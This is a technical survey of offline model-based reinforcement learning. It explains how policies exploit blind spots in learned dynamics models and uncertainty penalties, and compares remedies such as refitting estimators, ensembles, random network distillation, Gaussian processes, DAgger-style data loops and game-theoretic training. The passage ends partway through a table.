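# Refitting novelty estimators on policy-visited states and training uncertainty penalties adversarially against the policy

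## Background: how a policy finds the errors of an uncertainty penalty

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Many agents do some of this learning inside a learned model of their surroundings, because practice there costs less than practice on patients or public roads. An agent that seeks high reward tends to find the places where the model is wrong. A common safeguard is the uncertainty penalty, which subtracts more from the predicted reward where the model is less certain. This encourages the agent to stay where the predictions are accurate. But the measure of uncertainty is also learned, and the agent can find its errors too. Researchers have tried retraining the measure on the states that the agent now reaches, and training the agent against an opponent that acts to lower the agent's reward.

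### Basic terms

A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot, and an action a is what the agent does there. A policy π gives a probability to every available action in each state. After each action, the environment returns a numerical reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual goal of finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards along a run, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

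A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the state s and action a. A critic, or Q-function, estimates the total future reward a policy will obtain after taking a in s. It is trained to make Q(s,a) equal the immediate reward plus γ times the average Q at the next state. A policy's visitation distribution is how often it reaches each state and action. This distribution shifts whenever the policy changes, so data collected by one policy become less representative of the states and actions that later policies reach.

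That shift matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further contact with the environment. In online learning, the latest policy keeps collecting data, so a wrong estimate about a state gets corrected once the policy goes there. An offline agent collects no new data that could correct the error. Levine and colleagues give robotics, healthcare and driving as fields where people accept this limitation because running a partially trained policy is expensive or dangerous.

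### The penalised reward

The uncertainty penalty replaces the predicted reward with

r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

where u is a novelty estimator, a function that should be high for inputs unlike the training data and low for familiar ones, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The offline methods that popularised it date from 2020, when Yu, Thomas and colleagues proposed MOPO in *MOPO* (2020) and a second group independently proposed a close relative, MOReL.

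Yu and colleagues start from an identity for the gap between a policy's return in the learned model and its return in the real environment. The gap equals γ times a discounted sum, over the states and actions the policy visits in the model, of the model's error in the expected value of the next state. This error can't be computed because it depends on the policy's true value function, so they use an upper bound instead. If u(s,a) is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action, and λ is large enough, the penalised return in the model never exceeds the real return. (When u bounds the distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions and no reward exceeds r_max in size, λ = γ·r_max/(1−γ) is enough.) Maximising the penalised return therefore maximises a lower bound on the real return. The resulting policy's real return is at least that of any other policy,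 minus 2λ times the total u that the other policy accumulates in the model. In particular, it should roughly match the policy that collected the data, since the model is accurate on the states that policy visits.

The guarantee requires the condition to hold at every state and action, which no practical estimator achieves. Yu and colleagues use an ensemble of networks, each fitted independently to the same data. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest predicted spread. Yu and colleagues concede that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and tune λ, making it larger if u underestimates the true error.

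*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a penalty that grows with uncertainty. It trains four dynamics models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds the threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the model sends the agent to an absorbing state, HALT, where it receives a large negative reward at every step. MOPO's graded penalty lets a policy pass through uncertain regions and come back.

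Both groups used ensembles, and ensemble disagreement is the usual estimator today. The networks agree where data are plentiful and extrapolate differently where data are scarce. Their disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Another common choice is the prediction error of a distilled network. The designer fixes a randomly initialised network and trains another to reproduce its outputs on the dataset. The copy is close on familiar inputs and should be less accurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as u.

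The formula is still standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the generic form for offline learning with a model, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes pointwise penalties of this kind as typical of existing methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses it for policies on physical robots.

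The penalty can greatly improve a policy or make it worse. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the data came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The penalised policy scored 2,531 on average, while the same algorithm without the penalty scored 14. But on a benchmark dataset for a one-legged hopper, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, on a scale where an expert scores 100, with large variation between runs.

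### Why optimisation seeks out the errors

A blind spot is a state or action where the estimator gives low uncertainty but the model's prediction is badly wrong. Each policy update shifts probability towards the state–action pairs that score highest under r − λu, so it steers the agent towards blind spots with inflated predicted rewards. If one pair in ten thousand were a blind spot, an agent that wandered at random would spend only about a ten-thousandth of its time in blind spots, and they would do little harm.

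The policy seeks out states where the uncertainty penalty u is too small and the predicted reward is too high. Overestimating u does much less harm, because the policy avoids those states and may only miss something good. The final policy therefore encounters a biased sample of the estimator's errors, weighted toward those that make the policy look better than it is, so good average accuracy offers little protection. That average is also taken over the wrong states, since the estimator was trained on old data and the new policy visits a different distribution of states.

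The effect can occur without neural networks or long sequences of states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows it with a choice among several slot-machine arms. Picking the arm with the highest average payout in the records can go badly if some arm has only a few, lucky records, even when another arm is both good and well sampled. The paper's remedy is to compute a confidence interval for each arm and pick the arm with the highest lower end. The loss then depends only on how uncertain the best arm's estimate is, however poorly the other arms are sampled. An uncertainty penalty attempts the same thing in problems with many states, but without the guarantee that the interval contains the true value.

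Kidambi and colleagues optimised a policy in a learned model with no safeguard. On three of their four simulated robots, its actual performance rose at first and then fell quickly after a few hundred update steps, which they interpreted as over-exploitation of the model. With the HALT state in place, performance improved almost monotonically.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how accurate uncertainty estimators are on the states and actions that model-exploiting policies reach. They trained policies in the model without a penalty, kept those whose return the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined states and actions in the real simulator to get the true next states. They then compared six versions of u with the true error. The standard deviation across the ensemble did best. For the simulated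 half-cheetah, its rank correlation with the error was 0.82 on data from ordinary policies and 0.61 on data from the exploiting ones. For the hopper, it was 0.79 on both. Because the exploiting policies had trained without a penalty, the experiment measures how well u works where the model is weak. It did not test policies that had also trained against u, on which u could plausibly do worse.

Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties can be low for inputs far from the data, so a low u does not prove that an input is familiar. These low penalties are harmless where the model happens to extrapolate well, and they may even be part of why these methods succeed.

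### Fireballs that only the model let the agent put out

An early case of model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in a learned model by going where the model is wrong, predates these penalties. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the agent has to stay alive. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a network to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

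In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some episodes, kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move to extinguish it, which is impossible in the real game. The controller also received the network's internal memory as input, which they compare to having access to the game engine's internal state.

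They had one defence, a "temperature" setting that makes the model's predictions more random. After training at each temperature they tested the controller in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survives 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the controllers that scored almost perfectly in the model. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters stopped firing whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn and did not need to find a move that exploited the model. More noise closed the gap between scores in the model and in the real game, until the model became too hard to learn in.

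No uncertainty penalty was used here. With one, the policy would have to exploit errors in two learned functions instead of one, which it can do on inputs where both are wrong.

### A worked example

For example, a policy might face a single decision between two actions, A and B, with λ = 1. The model is right about A but badly wrong about B, and the estimator barely detects the error.

| | Action A | Action B |
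|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| True reward | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| u as estimated | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Penalised reward | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| u needed | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Penalised reward with that u | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The policy picks B, which scores 2.8, over A, which scores 0.9, and actually receives −2.0. If u were 2.5, B would score 0.5 and the policy would pick A instead. Any u above 2.1 would be enough to reject B, but the guarantee in MOPO requires u to cover the whole error of 5.0, which would bring B's score down to its true value of −2.0.

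Increasing λ is a poor substitute for correcting the estimates. With the faulty estimates, B scores higher than A until λ exceeds 20. By then A, which is perfectly safe, scores below −1.0, so doing nothing would score higher than A if that option were available with a reward of zero.

### Games between a policy and an opponent

One way to make a policy rely less on erroneous estimates is to train it as a player in a game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the move that does best against a given move of the opponent. In a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game, the leader moves first, knowing that the follower will then give its best response. The order of moves can determine who wins. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whoever has to show a coin first always loses.

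Jiang and Xie describe an offline learning method of this form. For each candidate policy, they collect all the critics that fit the data reasonably well and score the policy by the lowest value any of them assigns it. They then choose the policy with the highest score. The policy is the leader, and the most pessimistic plausible critic is the follower. Suppose that in the worked example the data are consistent with any reward for A between 0.9 and 1.1 and any reward for B between −2.0 and 3.0. The follower assigns 0.9 to A and −2.0 to B, so the policy's best choice is A.

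### New information or more pessimism

The follower would have given the same answer if B's true reward had been 3.0, because the data don't distinguish the two cases. The policy would then have missed the better action. This is the limit of adversarial co-training, in which the policy and an opponent (a dynamics model, a critic or a second policy) update in turn with opposed objectives. It makes the policy more cautious where the data are inconclusive, but it adds no information about the environment.

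Refitting does add real data. The designer takes the states that the current policy reaches, obtains the real outcome for each, and retrains the dynamics model or the novelty estimator with those states included. If one real trial of B returns −2.0, including it pushes the refitted model's prediction down from 3.0, though how far u moves depends on the kind of estimator. Somebody has to try B to get this outcome, which a strictly offline setting rules out.

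Ha and Schmidhuber's "World Models" made its learned model harder to exploit by raising the temperature, which required no new frames from the game. For harder tasks, the paper proposes a loop that repeats until the agent solves the task. The current controller plays the real game, the model is trained on the recorded data, and the controller is then trained in the updated model. The paper's own tasks were simple enough to need only one pass.

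## What refitting does to the uncertainty estimate at a visited state

Suppose the policy has settled on action B, and the designer refits the novelty estimator with B in its training data. Whether this helps depends on what the designer adds with B, because different choices move the penalised reward in different directions. The designer might try B in the real environment and add the observed outcome. Without a real trial, the designer might add B with no outcome or with the model's predicted outcome. Some methods instead label B as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and train the estimator to give it high uncertainty.

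### The worked example under each update

As before, λ is 1 and action A scores 0.9. A is familiar and has u = 0.1, so the table also lists u = 0.1 for B once the estimator has trained on B.

| | Before refitting | Real outcome added | No real outcome added | Marked out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward of B | 3.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| u for B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Penalised reward of B | 2.8 | −2.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
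| Policy's choice | B | A | B | A |
| Penalised reward if B were truly worth 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Policy's choice in that case | B | B | B | A |

The real outcome corrects the prediction, and the policy goes back to A. Without a real outcome, the new data doesn't contradict the prediction of 3.0, but u still falls because B is now a familiar input. The refit therefore makes B, the wrong choice, slightly more attractive to the policy.

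The change is slight only because u was already near its floor. Suppose the estimator had correctly assigned B a high uncertainty from the start, with u = 2.5. B would have scored 0.5, and the policy would have preferred A. But most policies try some actions at random during training, so this one would still visit B occasionally. Refitting on those visits without real outcomes would create a blind spot by lowering u to 0.1 and raising B's score to 2.9.

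Marking B as out of distribution returns the policy to A without a real trial. But as the last row shows, the policy would still reject B and earn 1.0 even if B were truly worth 3.0.

### What a real outcome can and cannot fix

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small example of why the real outcomes have to come from B itself. An input X is either 0 or 1, and every training example has X = 0, where the labels are coin flips. At X = 1 the label equals a hidden bit. No amount of data at X = 0 reduces the uncertainty about X = 1, but a single observation at X = 1 removes it. If each label at X = 1 is instead wrong one time in ten, the uncertainty starts at 0.37 nats (a unit of information) and, by Young's bound, is at most 0.08 nats after five observations. For an offline agent, X = 0 corresponds to the old dataset and X = 1 to wherever the new policy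 goes.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) use the model only where its epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. They report that this region typically grows as they retrain the model on real data collected by the current policy. They treat low uncertainty as a sign of low error, assuming the model has enough capacity to fit the environment.

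That assumption matters even when the outcomes are real. If the networks are too simple to represent a sharp drop in reward at B, more data will make them all converge to the same smoothed value, so their disagreement will vanish but the error will remain.

### Random network distillation

The standard form of the distilled-network estimator is random network distillation, or RND, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced for exploration. Call the fixed random network the target, f, and its trained copy the predictor, f̂, with weights θ. Training minimises

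L(θ) = E‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

over the inputs x that the agent has met, and u(x) is the same squared error at a single input.

The loss does not depend on what happened after x. The target value f(x) can be computed for any input, so every visited state is a complete training example by itself. Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with one other digit while keeping the total number of images fixed. The more examples of the other digit the mixture held, the lower the predictor's error on unseen images of that digit.

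This is the right behaviour for exploration. The agent receives the error as a bonus on top of the game's reward, and the bonus for a place shrinks as the agent returns to it. With the bonus as its only reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Burda and colleagues left outcomes out of the prediction because an agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next observation can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which it can never predict. A fixed target network has no such randomness.

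The same property makes RND fail as a penalty, because refitting it on the states the policy visits lowers u there even if the dynamics model is wrong. The RND loss can't use the real outcome, even when the designer has it. Only the dynamics model can learn from the outcome, so the designer has to refit both. If both train on the real trial of B, the prediction falls to −2.0 and B scores −2.1, but if only the RND predictor trains on it, B scores 2.9.

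Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided the problem by not refitting at all. They trained the predictor on the offline dataset, froze both networks, and only then trained the policy. Their penalty b(s,a) is the RND error on the state and action together, and they subtract it from the critic's value of the next action:

r + γ·E[Q(s′,a′) − b(s′,a′)]

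An earlier study had concluded that RND distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar actions too poorly to serve as a penalty. Nikulin and colleagues repeated its main experiment and found that RND distinguished them about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics. They suspected that the earlier study had used a predictor with two fewer layers than the target. A predictor larger than the target was also a problem because it sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs, creating a blind spot.

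Their first version still performed badly because the policy had difficulty lowering the penalty. When they removed the critic and trained the policy on the penalty alone, it often failed to find the dataset's actions, even though those had the lowest penalty. They fixed this by having the target network use the state to scale and shift features computed from the action, instead of joining state and action into one vector. The resulting method scored about as well as methods that can need dozens or hundreds of critics.

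*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) presents a later variant of RND that trains one predictor against several random target networks, which makes the bonus more consistent across equally visited states. The targets still depend only on the input, so the bonus, like RND's, does not depend on outcomes.

### Gaussian processes

With a Gaussian process, the effect of one visit can be calculated exactly. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x,x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Rasmussen and Williams's textbook chapter *Regression* derives the variance that remains at an input x after observations at inputs X:

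k(x,x) − k(x,X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹k(X,x)

Here K holds the kernel values between the observed inputs, and σ² is the variance of the observation noise. The observed values appear nowhere in the formula. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, one observation at x leaves

1 − 1/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0099

whatever the observation was. The standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.1.

The mean does depend on the observed value y, moving from a prior mean m to m + (y − m)/1.01. Suppose the process starts with a mean of 3.0 for B and a standard deviation of 1, which serves as u, so B scores 2.0. Observing the real reward of −2.0 moves the mean to −1.95, and B scores −2.05. Treating the model's own prediction of 3.0 as an observation leaves the mean at 3.0, and B scores 2.90. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, even though B was tried only in the first.

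The drop also spreads to neighbouring inputs. With a common kernel, exp(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart, the variance half a unit from B falls from 1 to 0.23, so nearby states that the policy never reached lose most of their penalty too. All of this assumes the designer keeps the kernel and noise settings fixed. If they were retuned after each observation, a surprising outcome could also change the variance.

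Researchers who choose experiments in batches use this property deliberately. *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) presents an algorithm that picks several experiments before any of their results are known. It favours inputs with a high predicted payoff or high uncertainty. After each pick, it reduces the variance as though the result had arrived, which steers the next pick away from similar inputs. *On Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes this as adding "hallucinated observations" equal to the current mean, which leave the mean unchanged and shrink the covariance.

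Desautels and colleagues corrected for the algorithm's overconfidence by widening every confidence interval. They proved that the standard deviation can't shrink by more than a factor of exp(I), where I is the information that the pending results would provide about the function. For the single observation of B above, exp(I) is about 10, which is the factor by which the standard deviation fell, from 1 to 0.1. *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (2020) notes that without such a correction the interval may no longer give a valid upper bound.

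The correction is less useful when the uncertainty estimate serves as a penalty. Widening all intervals tenfold returns B to 2.0, but it also lowers A, whose u is 0.1, from 0.9 to about zero. In the batch setting, real results also arrive later to replace the invented observations, but an offline agent's invented observations stay in the data.

### Ensembles trained on a shared guess

Ensembles behave differently, because each member learns to predict the outcome itself. Suppose five members predict rewards of 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3 for B. Their mean is 3.0 and their standard deviation is 0.2, as in the worked example. If the designer trains all of them on the mean as the label for B, each member moves towards 3.0. When they are halfway there, the standard deviation is 0.1 and B scores 2.9. With more training, the score approaches 3.0. The disagreement collapses because the members share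 one invented label. If each member trained on its own prediction instead, it would have no error to correct and the disagreement would not change.

Training ensemble members on a shared real outcome also shrinks their disagreement, but their predictions then converge on something true. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, the variance across an ensemble depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. This variance also equals the expected squared RND error, up to a constant factor. Real networks have finite width and learn features from their labels, so the result is only a guide to how they behave.

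Young's results are even less favourable to ensembles. Young proves that when predictors are trained across many datasets, their disagreement can fall to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In an experiment, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat. When networks fit one dataset exactly, their disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting.

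Some ensembles agree too much even when every label is real. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), independently trained members learned nearly the same function despite having different weights, and they kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that approximate engineering simulations, warns that members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Training on shared invented labels makes an ensemble's members agree even more.

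### Training the estimator to stay uncertain

One response is to train the members to disagree on chosen inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does this for classifiers of remote-sensing images. Its output heads share the same frozen features and training labels, so they can learn similar functions under ordinary training. An added objective encourages them to behave differently away from the familiar data. A similar objective applied to states the policy has visited would raise u at B without any trial of B. Training a classifier to treat visited states as negative examples, a method with roots in generative adversarial networks, has the same effect.

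Neither approach can tell a good unfamiliar state from a bad one, because neither uses the outcome. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to tell them apart with DOSER, a method that detects out-of-distribution actions and uses a learned dynamics model to decide how to treat them, instead of suppressing them all. To test how much DOSER relies on the dynamics model, the researchers replaced the fully trained model with copies saved after 10,000 or 20,000 of its 100,000 training steps. Performance dropped consistently, and on one half-cheetah dataset it could fall below that of a version with no dynamics model.

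A well-trained model may be accurate enough to do this sorting for moderately unfamiliar actions, but not at a blind spot, which is by definition a place where the model is inaccurate. A filter that relied on the model's prediction of 3.0 for B would let B through.

### How disagreement compares with the true error

A direct test would measure an ensemble's disagreement and its true error at the same states before and after a refit. No such test from 2025 or 2026 seems to be available, but several measurements from 2026 cover parts of the question.

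*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the ensemble behind *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model*, whose disagreement serves as the penalty for policies on a four-legged robot. The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 predicted steps, but at one step it was 8.3 times smaller than the error. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with about 68% if the spread were accurate.

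The shortfall grew with the horizon, so multiplying the penalty by a larger constant λ would not fix it. To cover the right share of errors, the spread had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 42 at 368 steps. Part of the cause is that the released code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member as the next input at each step. This keeps the members from drifting apart, much as training them on a shared guess would. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

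Singh also trained new models on some of the recorded episodes and withheld others, which is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The ratio of error to spread was about the same on training and withheld episodes at one step, but at 100 steps it was 0.65 times as large on the training episodes. Training on real outcomes therefore made the spread understate the error less over long predictions. The evidence is limited to one robot walking on flat ground, and Singh trained no policies, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

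How well disagreement ranks errors also depends on where the policy goes. In world models that predict compressed features of future observations, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027, no better than chance, when they were random. Ranking got worse as the starting situation or the later actions moved away from the training data. Combining disagreement with a score for how close an input lies to the training data improved the ranking overall. A policy that seeks out blind spots is likely to move toward inputs where disagreement is least informative, and lowering u there without real outcomes removes the little warning it still gives.

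## Refitting the dynamics model on data from the current policy

When the policy visits a state where the dynamics model's prediction is wrong, only adding the real outcome to the model's training data corrects the prediction. An agent that can still act in its environment can collect these outcomes by alternating between running its policy and refitting the model on the results. How well this works depends on which states the data come from and how much the policy changes between refits.

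### One round of the loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy in the real environment and records every transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. The designer adds these transitions to the dataset, usually keeping all the earlier ones.
3. The dynamics model trains on the enlarged dataset, and so does the novelty estimator if it is a separate network.
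4. The policy trains in the new model to maximise r − λu, and the next round starts with the improved policy.

In the worked example, one real trial of B makes the policy switch back to A. A scores 0.9 and earns 1.0, as the model predicted, and nothing changes after that.

A third action, C, has a true reward of 2.0, but the model predicts only 0.5 for it, with u = 0.3, so C scores 0.2. The policy never chooses C, so the loop never collects the outcome that would correct the estimate. Refitting fixes an overestimate because the policy chooses the action and gathers data on it, but an underestimate can last forever because the policy avoids the action. The uncertainty penalty makes underestimates harder to fix, because it subtracts most from the actions the agent has tried least.

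### DAgger

Control engineers fitted models, tested the resulting controllers and collected more data where they failed long before anyone had proved much about the method. The theory came from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert such as a human driver. The obvious method is to train a classifier on recordings of the expert to predict the expert's action in each state. But once the copy makes a mistake, it can reach states that the expert never visited, where it is likely to make more. If it errs with probability ε on the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in a run of T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed at 0.001 throughout the run.

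Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to deal with this. The expert controls the first round, and a policy trains on the expert's choices. That policy then controls the next round, and the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches. The designer adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. If a policy π has error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself, then

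J(π) ≤ J(π*) + kTε

where J is the expected total cost of a run, π* is the expert, and k is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost now grows with T instead of T², provided that the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If it can't, k may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

To show that the loop finds such a policy, Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a repeated prediction problem. In each round the learner commits to a policy, then incurs a loss on the states that policy reached. A learning method is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex. So if a single policy could copy the expert well on all the collected states, at least one policy trained along the way must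 copy the expert well on the states it reaches itself.

### From copying an expert to learning a model

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) extended the method to dynamics models. The environment returns the next state, which serves as the label, so no expert has to supply one.

They first analyse learning without a loop, which they call Batch. The designer samples transitions from a fixed exploration distribution ν, fits the best available model and finds a good policy π̂ in it. They count costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. For any other policy π′,

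J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′)·H·ε

Here ε_plan is the amount by which π′ outperforms π̂ inside the model, and ε is the model's average error on the training distribution. The factor H = γC/(1−γ)², where C is the range of the costs, converts an error about the next state into an error about the total cost. The coefficient c_π is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits a pair to how often ν samples it.

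The coefficient c_π′ is unavoidable, since no method can compete with a policy whose states it hardly ever samples. But c_π̂ depends on the learned policy, which nobody knows until the model is finished. Suppose ν samples some state-action pair once in 10,000 draws, the model's prediction there is completely wrong, and the learned policy spends all its time there. The error is the sum of absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities, which is at most 2, so this pair adds only 0.0002 to the average training error. Yet the model's error is 2 at every step the policy takes. Ross and Bagnell expect this model exploitation to happen in practice. The safest ν for Batch is often uniform over all states and actions, but the coefficients can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs.

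Their loop samples each new transition from ν with probability one half and from the current policy otherwise. When it samples from the policy, it runs the policy from the start, stops at each step with probability 1−γ, and keeps only the last transition. The model then trains on all the transitions so far, and the next policy is a near-optimal one for that model. After many rounds, the best policy in the sequence satisfies

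J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c_π′·H·(ε_model + ε_regret)

where ε_plan is now an average over the rounds, ε_model is the error of the best single model on all the collected data, and ε_regret shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The coefficient c_π̂ has gone. In words, if some model in the chosen class fits all the data well, and planning in the model works well, the loop finds a policy about as good as any policy whose states ν covers. If the loop fails despite good planning and good coverage, no model in the class fits the data, and the designer needs a richer class. Batch gives no such signal, since its model can fit the training data well and still produce a bad policy.

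The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one chosen at random from it. It applies to the last policy only if the visitation distributions converge, and Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee that they will.

### Why half the data come from a fixed distribution

The comparison with π′ needs the model to be accurate on the states the learned policy visits and on those π′ visits. Data from the current policy cover the first set, and data from ν stand in for the second, though this introduces the coefficient c_π′. If each source supplies half the data, the model's error on either one can be at most twice the average error on the whole dataset. If ν supplied only 1% of the data, the error on ν could be 100 times the average, so a large error there could have little effect on the fit.

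Keeping a fixed share of data from ν matters when no model in the class is exactly right, which is what "agnostic" means in the paper's title. When a model can't fit all the data, the fit favours whatever makes up most of the dataset. Without the fixed share, data from the learned policies would increasingly outweigh data from ν. The model could then become very accurate around a mediocre policy and lose accuracy on the states that better policies visit.

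Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. One task was to hover in strong noise, with or without a delay in the controls, and the other was to circle an axis with the nose pointing inward. They tried three versions of ν: states near the desired path, states visited by an expert controller, and states visited by the same expert with noise added to its controls. The loop beat Batch with all three on both tasks. When hovering, Batch did well with only one version of ν in each case, not necessarily the same one, while the loop eventually did well with all three.

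An older algorithm by Abbeel and Ng shows what the expert half of the data contributes. It uses expert data only in the first round and adds data from the learned policy in every later round. In the hovering task with a delay, it collected 100 transitions in each of 100 rounds, so expert data ended up as about 1% of the total. The algorithm improved on the initial policy and then plateaued, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data.

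The loop also outperformed the expert at hovering. The expert used a linear approximation of the true equations of motion around the hover state. The noise and the delay kept pushing the helicopter into other states, where this approximation was less accurate. The loop fitted its linear model to the states that the helicopter reached.

### The loop as a game

*A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) describes the loop as a game with two players. The policy player chooses π to maximise its return in the learned model. The model player chooses the model to minimise its prediction error on the states that π reaches in the real environment. Unlike the opponent in adversarial co-training, the model player gains nothing by lowering the policy's return, so the game is not zero-sum.

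At an equilibrium, neither player can improve alone. The policy is the best one for the model, and the model is accurate wherever the policy goes. For a pair that comes close to this, the gap in real return between the best possible policy π* and the policy π has the bound

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε_π + 2γR√ε_M/(1−γ)² + 2R·D/(1−γ)

Here ε_π is how far π falls short of the best policy in the model, ε_M is the model's error on the states π reaches, and R is the largest reward. D is the distance between the states π* would visit in reality and the states it would visit in the model. D is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they don't overlap.

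The proof splits the gap into three differences. The first is between the returns of π* and π in the model, which is at most ε_π because π is nearly the best policy there. The second is between π's returns in the model and in reality, which the ε_M term bounds because the model is accurate on the states π visits. The third is between the returns of π* in reality and in the model. The model may never have trained on the states π* visits, so nothing in the game reduces this difference.

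Action C shows what the D term allows. Once the policy has settled on A, the model predicts A's reward perfectly and A scores highest in the model. Both players are content, and the first two terms are zero. The policy earns 1.0 where C would have earned 2.0, and the D term has to account for the whole gap. (In the paper the model's errors concern the next state, with the reward function known, but the logic is the same.)

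The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. The last term is 200·D, so the bound is vacuous when D is above one half. The ε_M term alone exceeds 100 unless ε_M is below about 0.000025. The bound is still useful for showing where a loss can come from and that more data from the same policy can't remove all of it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the last term to the exploration problem and call it unavoidable when seeking the globally best policy. They suggest starting runs from a wide range of states so that the model trains on a wider range too. Ross and Bagnell's fixed distribution also widens the training data, but their bound contains c_π′ instead of D.

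### Four ways to take turns

The game leaves open how far each player should move before the other responds. Let π_k and M_k be the policy and the model after round k. Rajeswaran and colleagues compare four schemes:

| Scheme | Policy update | Model update |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | One small step in M_k | One small step on data from π_k |
| Full best responses | Best policy for M_k | Best fit to data from π_k |
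| Policy as leader | One small step in M_{k+1} | Best fit to data from π_k, before the policy moves |
| Model as leader | Best policy for M_k, before the model moves | One small step on data from π_{k+1} |

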